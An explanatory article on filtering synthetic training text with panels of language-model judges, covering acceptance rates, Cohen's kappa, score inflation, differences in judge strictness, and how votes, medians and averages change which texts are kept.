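# Filtering synthetic text by majority vote of several language-model judges, and how the vote is calibrated

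## What a panel of model judges does in a synthetic-data pipeline

Synthetic text is text that a language model writes for use as training or test data. Developers use it when people have not written enough of the kind they need, such as exam questions with worked answers or long customer-service conversations. The model that writes the text is called the generator. Its output varies in quality, so many developers filter it. Other language models, called judges, grade each text against written criteria. Several judges that grade the same text separately make up a panel. In the simplest arrangement, a text stays in the dataset if most of the panel passes it. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same texts.

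### More text than anyone can read

Generating text costs so little that developers can produce more than they need and discard the failures. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, wanted pairs of transcripts in which an AI agent serves a customer, with one transcript visibly better than the other. Getting 1,000 pairs past two judges took 1,673 attempts and cost $23.63, including the rejects. Other pipelines discard far more. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, rejected and regenerated 4,433 candidate questions to reach a final middle-school set of 1,078.

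People cannot do this sorting at the scale of modern datasets. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) released more than a billion synthetic pairs of instructions and answers in *FineInstructions*. A person who spent one minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need over 8,000 years to read them all. Even with much smaller sets, people usually read only a sample. For *BharatSynthQA* (2026), a set of questions and answers about Indian temples, human graders read 200 pairs, while a judge model graded all 131,494 at about 33 cents per thousand, or roughly $43 in total. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) adds that expert reviewers are scarce, that queues cause delay, and that people make mistakes when they repeat the same check all day. That paper is about code review, but the same problems probably apply to reading synthetic exam questions.

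Simple rules take even less computation, and most pipelines start with them. In *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, a first pass removes incomplete answers, duplicates, and Chinese text with too much English mixed in. Schroeder and colleagues used a readability formula to keep their middle-school questions between grades 5 and 9. But rules cannot check meaning. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, points out that string matching can confirm that a quoted passage is real, but not that the argument resting on it is sound. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *ComplexIF* that a program can count words or look for a keyword but can't reliably tell whether a reply suits its audience. Rules even fail at tasks that look mechanical. When Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) checked answers by exact matching in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, the check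 penalised one company's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style, because the reference answers used the American one.

### One text, three judges

Suppose a generator writes a question for 13-year-olds about why the Moon has phases, and answers that the Earth's shadow falls across the Moon. The answer is fluent, the right length and easy to read, so it passes every rule-based check, but it is false. The phases come from the angle at which we see the Moon's sunlit half, while the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses.

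The pair now goes to three judges. Each gets the same rubric, which contains the written criteria and the scale, here 1 to 5 for accuracy. None sees another's score. Developers may also hide where a text came from, as *SGHA* (2026) did when five judges scored competing methods for finding research problems. A judge can still favour text from its own model family without seeing a label.

The cut-off is the lowest score that counts as a pass. If the judges score the pair 2, 4 and 5 and the cut-off is 4, the pair gets one fail and two passes. A majority rule would keep the pair despite its mistake, while a unanimity rule would discard it.

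Both settings vary in practice. Among pipelines with a single judge, *FineInstructions* keeps pairs that score at least 4 out of 5, *LegalOne* requires 7 out of 10 on every criterion, and *BharatSynthQA* keeps only pairs that score 5 out of 5 for correctness. Among panels, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a majority rule for examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Schroeder and colleagues dropped any question on which their three judges disagreed, which removed 45 questions from the middle-school set. Chang and colleagues ran their judges in sequence and gave each a veto, so the second judge graded only what the first had passed.

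Some pipelines can send a text to a person instead of keeping or discarding it. For the physics benchmark *PhysAlign* (2026), model screening of 5,594 generated test items approved 3,370, rejected 1,128 and marked 1,089 for further review; the other seven model calls failed. The developers revised the 1,089 marked items, and human reviewers then approved all of them.

### Counting the filter's mistakes

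To learn how often a filter errs, developers need a human-labelled set, which is a sample of texts that people have graded. Chang and colleagues sampled 150 of their transcript pairs before any filtering and had six annotators grade them, three to a pair. A pair counts as good here if most of its annotators preferred the transcript that the generator had intended as the better one. With that definition, the published percentages work out as follows.

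| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Bad | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 104 | 46 | 150 |

Four rates describe this filter:

- The true acceptance rate is the share of good texts that pass: 88 of 110, or 80%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of bad texts that pass: 16 of 40, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of kept texts that are good: 88 of 104, or 85%.
- Yield is the share of all generated texts that the filter keeps: 104 of 150, or 69%.

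A precision of 85% sounds respectable next to a false acceptance rate of 40%. The two fit together because 73% of the pairs were good before any judge graded them. If *g* is the share of good texts in the raw pool, then

precision = (true acceptance × *g*) / (true acceptance × *g* + false acceptance × (1 − *g*)),

and the bottom line of that fraction is the yield. Now give the same two judges a worse generator, one that gets only 30% of its texts right. If their acceptance rates hold, then out of 1,000 texts they keep 240 good ones and 280 bad ones, and precision falls to 46%. So a developer who changes the generator can't assume that the old precision still applies.

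The same study suggests that a second judge may add little. After the first judge, 114 pairs remained, of which 96 were good. The second judge removed ten more, eight of them good, so precision rose only from 84.2% to 84.6%. Ten pairs are too few to prove much, but the result fits a wider pattern in which judges err on the same texts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent voters.

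A strict cut-off does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate. In *DKL* (2026), a single judge scored question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those that scored 10. It still accepted about 29% of the pairs that people had called ill-formed.

Whether it is worse to accept bad text or to reject good text depends on the use. Ullah and Serwadda, whose judges reviewed database queries, argue that false acceptances are worse, since a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, whereas a rejected good one goes to a human. Makers of training data also have reason to prefer false rejections, because generating more text is cheap. But a filter that keeps rejecting one kind of good text also changes what the dataset is about.

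### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often describe a judge by how well it agrees with people, or with another judge. Raw percentages flatter it. Two graders who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items. Both passed 8,043 and both failed 1,116, so they agreed on 92.8%. The DeepSeek judge passed 82.1% of items overall and the Qwen judge 88.0%. If they had given verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.821 × 0.880 + 0.179 × 0.120 = 74.4% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.928 − 0.744) / (1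 − 0.744), or about 0.72.

In *PersonaHate* (2026), six judges labelled synthetic posts for hate speech. Their labels matched the human majority on only 87.0% of a 400-post sample, yet kappa was 0.727, slightly higher than in *ARE-bench*. Pairs of human annotators reached a kappa of just 0.411 with each other, so the human labels are not fully consistent either. In *ComplexIF*, pairs of judges agreed on 94–96% of items, but kappa was only 0.53–0.64, with around 90% of items passing under any judge. Verga and colleagues call a kappa above 0.6 moderate and above 0.8 strong, but note that opinions differ.

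Kappa treats a disagreement between two judges the same whichever judge passed the item. In *ARE-bench*, the two judges disagreed on 715 items, and in 648 of those the Qwen judge passed what the DeepSeek judge failed. A developer deciding what to keep therefore also needs each judge's acceptance rate.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. It can mean choosing the rubric's wording and the pass mark so that verdicts match human labels. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used "judge calibration" in this sense when it revised a judge's prompt about 50 times against human reviews, raising kappa from 0.37 to 0.55. *SGHA* used the word more loosely, for a check on known examples before the real scoring began, without changing the rubric.

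The other job is probability calibration, which leaves the votes unchanged and maps each pattern of votes to the probability that the text is good. If a developer finds that texts with two passes out of three are good 60% of the time, that pattern should be assigned a probability of 60%, not the 67% that the vote count might suggest. Over many texts, 80% of those assigned a probability of 80% should be good. A developer can choose a sensible cut-off for the panel without working out these probabilities.

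### From one judge to a panel

Using a single strong model as a judge became common from 2023. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) traces the practice to work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues and to a method called G-Eval. Zheng and colleagues showed that a model's verdicts could stand in for human preferences at scale. In G-Eval, the judge reasons step by step before it gives a score.

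In 2024 Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, proposed replacing the single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. They used Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They took the majority vote when the verdict was right or wrong, but averaged the scores on a five-point scale because three judges often produced no majority. They compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, on three sets of factual questions whose answers people had also graded. The panel agreed with the human graders more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, as measured by kappa. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 at the prices of the time.

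The panel's advantage was less clear than this result suggests. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel, and on one of the other sets Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel that included it. The models are also long out of date. Panels of large frontier models are now common. Both *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) and the legal study *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) take majority votes among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

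### Ranking models and filtering texts

Verga and colleagues built their panel to evaluate models, not to filter training data, and much of the research on judges has the same purpose. The difference matters because a ranking can stay correct despite errors that would hurt a filter. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives the example of a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but may still put the class in the right order. In *ComplexIF*, changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, but all three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of items.

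Differences in strictness between judges don't average out in a filter, because each verdict determines whether a particular text is kept. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the same assertions. If those assertions had been candidate training texts, the most lenient judge alone would have kept about 50% more of them than the strictest.

Even a ranking of models is reliable only when the judge's errors affect all the models equally. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-grade 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine AI systems, all previously decided by human users. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and found values from 0.17 to 0.89. The lowest-scoring judge, GPT-6 Luna, favoured Anthropic's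 systems much more than the human voters did, and adding more contests does not remove that kind of bias. A developer who wants to use a judge as a filter therefore still has to measure its acceptance rates on human-labelled texts of the kind the generator writes, even if the judge is known for ranking models well.

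## How one judge scores a text, and why scores run high

How many texts a judge passes depends on which model is used and what the developer sends it. In *DKL*, the judge was Llama 3.1 70B. It received a question, its answer and a rubric worth ten points: up to 3 for factual accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clear language and 3 for usefulness in training a model. It returned a short explanation and a score for each criterion, then the total. It did not receive the technical handbook that the question was about, so it could check the facts only against its own knowledge.

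A text can get a high total score despite an error that should disqualify it. Suppose this judge grades the answer that says the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, and gives it 0 of 3 for accuracy. The answer can still get the other seven points if the judge gives it full marks for clarity, relevance and form. With a cut-off of 7, the developer would keep a text that the judge had marked as false. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion, as *LegalOne* does, prevents this. A single overall score can also be high despite such an error, and the developer can't check it against scores for each criterion.

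The judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had a narrower job. Each received a question about an office document, an AI system's answer, and one assertion that a good answer should contain, for instance that a company's revenue in the base year was $1,500 million. The judge gave its reasons and then a verdict of true or false. It was told not to use outside knowledge, to accept different wording with the same meaning, and to mark a half-met assertion as false unless the assertion allowed for partial matches. Experts had written and checked the assertions, so the judge only had to decide whether the answer contained them. Developers filtering new synthetic text rarely have such a reference, but if the text was generated from a source document, they can at least give the judge that document.

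Good yes-or-no questions take effort to write. The benchmark's experts wrote sound answers fairly easily, but their assertions often combined two claims or made no sense outside the original answer. For example, one assertion was only that downloads should be blocked, and the revised version specified sensitive documents and non-compliant devices. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds of such revision.

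### Scales, criteria and repeated runs

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to filter texts, but a score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 also lets the developer adjust the cut-off, provided that the judge uses the numbers consistently.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the scoring scale changes a judge's scores. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to six sets of questions on 13 different scales, using the same criteria each time, and every score was then converted to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on the 0–10 scale. Individual scores moved more than the averages. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 20% of the scores by more than 10 points. The coarser steps of the 0–5 scale can't account for a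 difference that large, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of it. On MATH-500, where answers are plainly right or wrong, only 4.8% of the scores moved that far.

Scores run high partly because the judge tends to give certain numbers. When Kim and colleagues set a range of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, though 7.0 on that range is equivalent to only 80 out of 100. No developer would choose such a scale, but the test suggests that the judge often picks a familiar number near the top without working out where it lies in the range.

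A judge's score for the same text also varies from run to run. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of the same response from each judge, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common rating. The obvious remedy is to average several runs, which also produces scores such as 4.3 that break ties between texts that would both have received a 4.

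Having one judge score a text several times makes the score more stable but does little for its accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on the 0–1000 scale of the national exam. Run-to-run variation made up only about a fifth of the variance that came from the judging. The rest came from each judge's general strictness and its stable opinions of particular essays. Repeated scoring removes neither, so it "sharpens a biased estimate", as Sunkavalli puts it. Developers can get much of the same stability by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, the cheaper judges were already highly consistent on a single run.

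When a grader scores a text on several criteria, their general impression affects every score, so a well-written essay also gets good marks for its argument. Educational researchers call this halo. Language-model judges show it when they score all the criteria in one call. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each of the exam's five criteria in a separate call, and the median excess correlation between the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This takes five calls instead of one, and the test did not measure whether the grades became more accurate. The extra calls might still be worth the money for the Moon answer, because a judge that scores only accuracy may be less likely to reward fluent prose.

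### Which choices matter most

The broadest comparison of these choices is Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), which tested ten models as judges on two kinds of task. In the first, the judges rated 501 machine-written sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average of 10 to 15 people's ratings per sentence. They tried every combination of model, four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which ranged from a bare instruction to a description of each point on the scale with examples. In the second task, the judges were given the verified answers to very hard exam questions and marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro as right or wrong. Here the researchers varied the model, the prompt and the amount of reasoning before the verdict.

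The table shows the average effect of changing one choice while holding the others fixed. Bias is the judge's average rating minus the human average.

| What changed | Shift in bias, in points on a 1–7 scale | Verdicts that flipped, all 600 answers | Verdicts that flipped, 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.11 | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Scale | 0.13 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt detail | 0.10 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
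| Reasoning effort | not tested | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model causes the most disagreement. The results of the right-or-wrong task support this, especially for the ambiguous answers. In the rating task, the scale affected the average rating slightly more than the model did, mainly because of the −3 to 3 scale. On that scale, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because zero reads as "neutral" and not as the midpoint of a range. With that scale excluded, the effect of scale on toxicity ratings fell from 0.19 points to 0.07. The model had more influence than the scale did on whether a judge rated too high or too low.

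Scores on the finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, were somewhat closer to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.44 points against 0.55 for the two coarser scales. But the researchers also cite work by Weiyue Li and colleagues in which judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale. The evidence doesn't settle which scale is best, but it gives developers a reason to keep the same scale once they have set a cut-off.

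The judges were right on 96.5% of the exam answers, but most of the correct labels came from the judges themselves. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and the researchers used that shared verdict as the correct label. An error that nearly all the set-ups made would therefore count as correct. The judges' task was also easier than a filter's usually is, because they had the verified answer to compare with.

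The prompt affected the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. Wrong answers that the judges passed made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts and cheaper models because accuracy is about the same either way. That advice suits someone who counts all errors equally, but a developer who would rather lose a good text than keep a bad one has reason to use the longer prompt. Their suggestion to use less reasoning per verdict looks safer, since it changed neither accuracy nor the balance of errors.

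### Harmless changes to the text

A reliable judge should give a text the same score if someone adds a blank line. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation built a tool that checks this (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026). It takes texts with known grades and changes their layout, paraphrases them, or makes them longer or shorter without altering the content. It also resubmits some texts unchanged and rewrites others to reverse the correct verdict. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays and on two sets of AI responses to harmful requests. The figures below show how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected score.

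| Change to the text | Essays, scored 1–6 | HarmBench, yes or no | FORTRESS, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. The judges gave the expected score to just 38% of the unchanged essays, so low figures after a layout change can't be attributed to the layout alone. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did more damage than layout changes. Each test also used only about ten texts, so one or two different verdicts can move a judge's result by 10 or 20 percentage points.

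Two other results seem more useful for a filter. The judges were much less dependable on the six-point scale than on yes-or-no questions. An exact match is harder with six options, but the average miss on unchanged essays was between 0.4 and 1.1 points, enough to move many texts across a cut-off. The judges also recognised only half to two-thirds of the texts that had been changed to reverse the correct verdict. A language model wrote the changed versions, and some may have been faulty, although the human reviewers accepted them. If this second result holds up on larger samples, it matters more to a filter than sensitivity to blank lines, because a bad synthetic text often looks much like a good one.

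### Score inflation

Judges that score on a scale often give scores near the top. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave its own answers a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 cases. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges score the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen models, especially the larger one, gave mostly scores close to 10, while two of OpenAI's open-weight models used a broad part of the scale.

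Scores are inflated when weak texts score high too, so high scores alone don't show inflation. GPT-5-mini may have answered most of those questions correctly, and a correct answer deserves full marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows inflation more directly, using pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had preferred one. The preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and a smaller model, InternLM2.5, did so in 16.9%. In many of the remaining pairs, the two responses tied.

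Nobody has isolated a single cause of high scores. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism behind their results remains unclear. Judges' habit of favouring certain numbers near the top of the scale probably contributes, and so do short prompts, which made judges more forgiving in the exam task. The rubric can also raise scores. In *DKL*, four of the ten points were for relevance and clear language, which language models produce easily even when the facts are wrong. A judge with no reference may give full marks simply because it has found no fault.

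Judges do not always score high. Of the 12 judges that graded the Brazilian essays, 11 were harsher than the human graders. On a second collection of essays in English, every judge was harsher, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average. Judges may be harsher on school essays because these have visible mistakes in spelling and structure, which synthetic text seldom has. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a different tendency, in which judges pull clinical ratings towards the middle of the scale.

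When scores cluster on a few values, a filter has few cut-offs to choose from. If a judge gives 79% of texts a 5 out of 5, even the strictest cut-off passes 79% of them. A developer who wants only the best half cannot get it from a single run of that judge on that scale.

### Lenient and strict judges

Two equally accurate judges can make opposite mistakes. Dev and colleagues gave judges 32 transcripts of AI agents at work. Sixteen had violations inserted, and a model had edited the other 16 to meet the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and passed 15 of the good transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Each was right 26 times out of 32, but as a filter Claude would have let in five bad transcripts and Gemini two.

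The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* differed even more, although they all used the same detailed prompt. The pass rates given earlier were 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 53.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of the assertions. Since their pass rates were 21.8 points apart, Claude must have been the one that passed the assertion in almost all of these disagreements (about 21.9% of all assertions, against 0.1% that only Gemini passed). The two judges seem to have ranked the assertions in much the same order but set different thresholds for passing them. The same arithmetic puts GPT-5.4 between them, with few exceptions, so its verdict would usually decide a majority vote.

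*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose judges differed in strictness. The task needed synthetic scientific papers that copied from several real ones without making it too obvious. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the candidates on the same rubric, and GPT-5.4 then picked 200, using the scores and its own reading of the papers. Both judges scored the selected papers higher on average than the rejected ones, but Gemini's averages were higher than Claude's for both groups. The selected papers averaged 8.03 from Gemini and 6.05 from Claude, while the rejected papers averaged 5.89 and 4.82.

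The organisers used no fixed cut-off, but if they had kept every paper that scored at least 7, the average selected paper would have passed with Gemini and failed with Claude. The published figures don't include the spread of the scores. If both judges' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini would have passed about 75% of the selected papers and Claude about 26%. A filter that required both judges to pass a paper would therefore have depended mostly on Claude's scores.

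### Making scores comparable

The simplest repair is to describe the points on the scale, so that a 4 has a stated meaning. In the toxicity task, the prompt with full descriptions and examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 points to 0.12. For sentiment it made almost no difference, since the judges already agreed closely with people. Kim and colleagues found that they could remove much of the effect of awkward scales by adding one instruction, to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. With the range of 6.2 to 7.2, the share of MATH-500 scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because "excellent" is harder to define than "correct". Judges can also differ in strictness even when they share a description. Claude Opus 4.6 and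 Gemini 3.1 Pro shared worked examples and explicit rules but still applied very different thresholds.

Another option is to give each judge its own cut-off. Based on the PAN averages, a score of 7 from Gemini is about halfway between its averages for rejected and selected papers, and the equivalent score from Claude is about 5.5. Subtracting a fixed amount would be less exact, because the gap between the two judges was 1.07 points on the rejected papers and 1.98 on the selected ones.

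Matching two judges in this way makes them consistent with each other, but both can still be wrong. Developers need human labels to set the pass mark correctly, and some errors remain even then. Sunkavalli measured how far each judge was from the human average on 100 human-graded Brazilian essays, then subtracted that difference from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160 on the 1,000-point scale. Using only ten essays brought it down to 167. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, had wrongly failed 56% of all essays, and the correction cut this to 10%. But wrongly passed essays rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

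A cut-off for one judge also stops being valid when the provider updates the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. A developer who kept the old cut-off would have seen fewer texts pass and might have blamed the generator. Sunkavalli suggests grading a fixed set of texts again after each update. Twenty essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100.

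Normalisation does the adjustment automatically. A z-score measures how far a text lies from the judge's own average:

z = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation.

A strict judge's 6 and a lenient judge's 8 can then come out equal. Ranking goes further and uses only the order, for example by keeping the top 30% of each judge's list. Some evidence supports trusting the order more than the numbers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* compared different prompts for two judges and found that the scores shifted but the rankings had correlations above 0.9. Each of those rankings averaged 64 runs per solution, though, so a single run would give a less stable order.

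Both methods assume that the batches are about equally good. If a generator gets worse and most of its output is false, the top 30% still passes, and if it improves, the filter discards good text. Both methods also work poorly when most scores are the same. If a judge gives 79% of texts a 5 and the rest a 4, its average is 4.79 and its standard deviation is 0.41, so a one-point difference becomes almost two and a half standard deviations. The z-score makes a coarse judgement look precise, and ranking can't order the tied 79%. More elaborate corrections can also do worse than simple ones. When Sunkavalli matched the whole distribution of a judge's scores to the human one, the typical error was 178 points, larger than when subtracting the average difference.

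The last option is to leave the high scores uncorrected and keep only the texts with full marks. *DKL* did this with the ten-point rubric described earlier. Since the total was a sum, a score of 10 required full marks on all four criteria, so good style could no longer make up for a known factual error. *DKL* applied the filter to test questions about two technical handbooks, reducing one set from 425 questions to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. In a sample of 100 questions, experts had marked 24 as ill-formed, meaning that the question or its answer was vague, incomplete or hard to understand without the original document. The filter removed 17 of those 24, or about 71%.

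The paper does not report how many good questions the filter also removed, but its figures allow an estimate. Experts had found 18% of the sampled questions ill-formed for the first handbook and 30% for the second. If the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed questions in each full set, the rest of the questions it removed were good, and they made up about 15% of all the good questions. The share of good questions would then have risen from 82% to about 93% for the first handbook and from 70% to about 87% for the second. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 24 ill-formed examples.

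The seven that got through may be due more to the rubric than to the cut-off. The experts looked for questions that make no sense without the document. One question the filter did catch referred to "the second volume" without identifying the storage system it belonged to. Yet none of the rubric's four criteria covers missing context, and the closest covers only clear language. A question can be clearly worded and still be impossible to answer without the document, and a judge that follows the rubric will give it 10 out of 10.

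## Turning scores into votes and votes into a decision

Once three judges have scored a text, the developer has to turn the three scores into one decision. Most panels either convert each score into a pass or a fail and count the passes, or average the scores and apply the cut-off to the average. The two methods can give different results. With a cut-off of 7, a text that scores 9, 7 and 3 gets two passes out of three, but its average is 6.3. A text that scores 10, 6 and 6 gets one pass, but its average is 7.3.

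Averaging would have rejected the false answer about the Moon's phases, which scored 2, 4 and 5 against a cut-off of 4. Two of the three judges passed it, but its average of 3.7 is below the cut-off. A score far below the others counts for more in an average than in a vote, which helps when the dissenting judge has found a real error and hurts when it has misread the text.

### Votes, averages and medians

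With an odd number of judges and one shared cut-off, a majority vote gives the same decision as applying the cut-off to the median score. For example, with three judges and a cut-off of 7, the median is the second-highest score, and it reaches 7 exactly when at least two of the scores do. Requiring *k* passes is the same as applying the cut-off to the *k*th highest score, so requiring unanimity is the same as applying it to the lowest. If each judge has its own cut-off, the developer can subtract that cut-off from the judge's score and check whether the median difference is at least zero.

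Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that the median requires only a scale ordered from low to high. An average makes sense only if the steps are also equal, so that going from 6 to 7 means as much as going from 9 to 10. Scores from judges that favour certain numbers near the top of the scale probably don't meet that condition. The median also ignores how extreme an outlying score is. If the third judge had given the first text a 1 instead of a 3, the text's average would have dropped to 5.7, but its median would still have been 7.

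Choosing the median or the average often changes the result. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that interview legal clients and write memos, takes the median of three judges' scores. It also recalculated 168,383 sets of three scores using the average. On the two measures that depend most on professional judgment, about half of the results moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was largest when two judges gave a 1 and the third gave a 0, which makes the median 1 and the average 0.67, a score no judge gave. The comparison doesn't show whether the median or the average is more accurate.

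Two studies did compare the methods with human scores, though neither was about filtering. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) used three small open models to grade how well passages answered search queries, from 0 to 3. Taking the most common grade gave a kappa of 0.254 to 0.262, depending on how ties were broken, and averaging gave 0.250. Averaging was slightly ahead on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can give credit for near misses. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

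*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined scores from reworded versions of the same prompt, not from different models. On three datasets, averages had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score. Accepting a score only if more than half of the runs agreed on it gave the highest correlations, 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule seems to leave out texts without such agreement. When the researchers used the average for those texts, the correlation fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, and on two of the three datasets it was lower than for plain averaging. Much of the rule's advantage therefore probably came from skipping the hard cases. A filter can also discard those texts, but doing so lowers its yield.

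### Scores on several criteria

If the rubric has several criteria, the developer also has to choose whether to first combine the judges' votes on each criterion or each judge's scores into an overall verdict. Suppose a text must pass on accuracy, relevance and clarity, and each of three judges fails it on a different one. Every criterion gets two passes out of three, so a majority vote on each criterion keeps the text, although all three judges would have rejected it. Other voting rules can produce such conflicts too. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more judgments depend on one another, no rule that meets six fairly mild conditions can always avoid them. These conditions include treating all judges alike and settling each question only from the answers to that question.

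*Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a panel that ran into this problem. Four judges refereed moves in a wargame, and each gave a move a difficulty and a bonus to the player's roll. One judge gave a difficulty of 17 with a bonus of 9, and another gave 11 with a bonus of 3, but both pairs imply a 65% chance of success. The developers first took the median difficulty and the median bonus separately, which could pair one judge's difficulty with another's bonus. They later converted each judge's pair into a probability before taking the median. The two rules gave different results on 307 of 378 rulings.

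For a filter, the equivalent is to have each judge give an overall verdict and then count the verdicts. This is stricter than voting on each criterion, so it rejects more good texts. If each judge wrongly fails a good text on each criterion 5% of the time, and all these errors are independent, counting overall verdicts keeps 94.5% of good texts, while voting on each criterion keeps 97.8%.

### How votes change precision

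If *n* judges each pass a certain kind of text with probability *p*, and they err independently, the probability of at least *k* passes is

P(at least *k* of *n*) = sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* judges out of *n*. For two passes out of three, this comes to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The developer works it out twice, once with the true acceptance rate and once with the false acceptance rate.

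Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 texts are good, and each of three judges independently passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. The probability that at least two judges pass a text is then 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972 for a good text and 3 × 0.09 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.216 for a bad one.

| Rule | Good texts kept | Bad texts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 6,300 (90.0%) | 900 (30.0%) | 87.5% |
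| At least one of three | 6,993 (99.9%) | 1,971 (65.7%) | 78.0% |
| At least two of three | 6,804 (97.2%) | 648 (21.6%) | 91.3% |
| All three | 5,103 (72.9%) | 81 (2.7%) | 98.4% |

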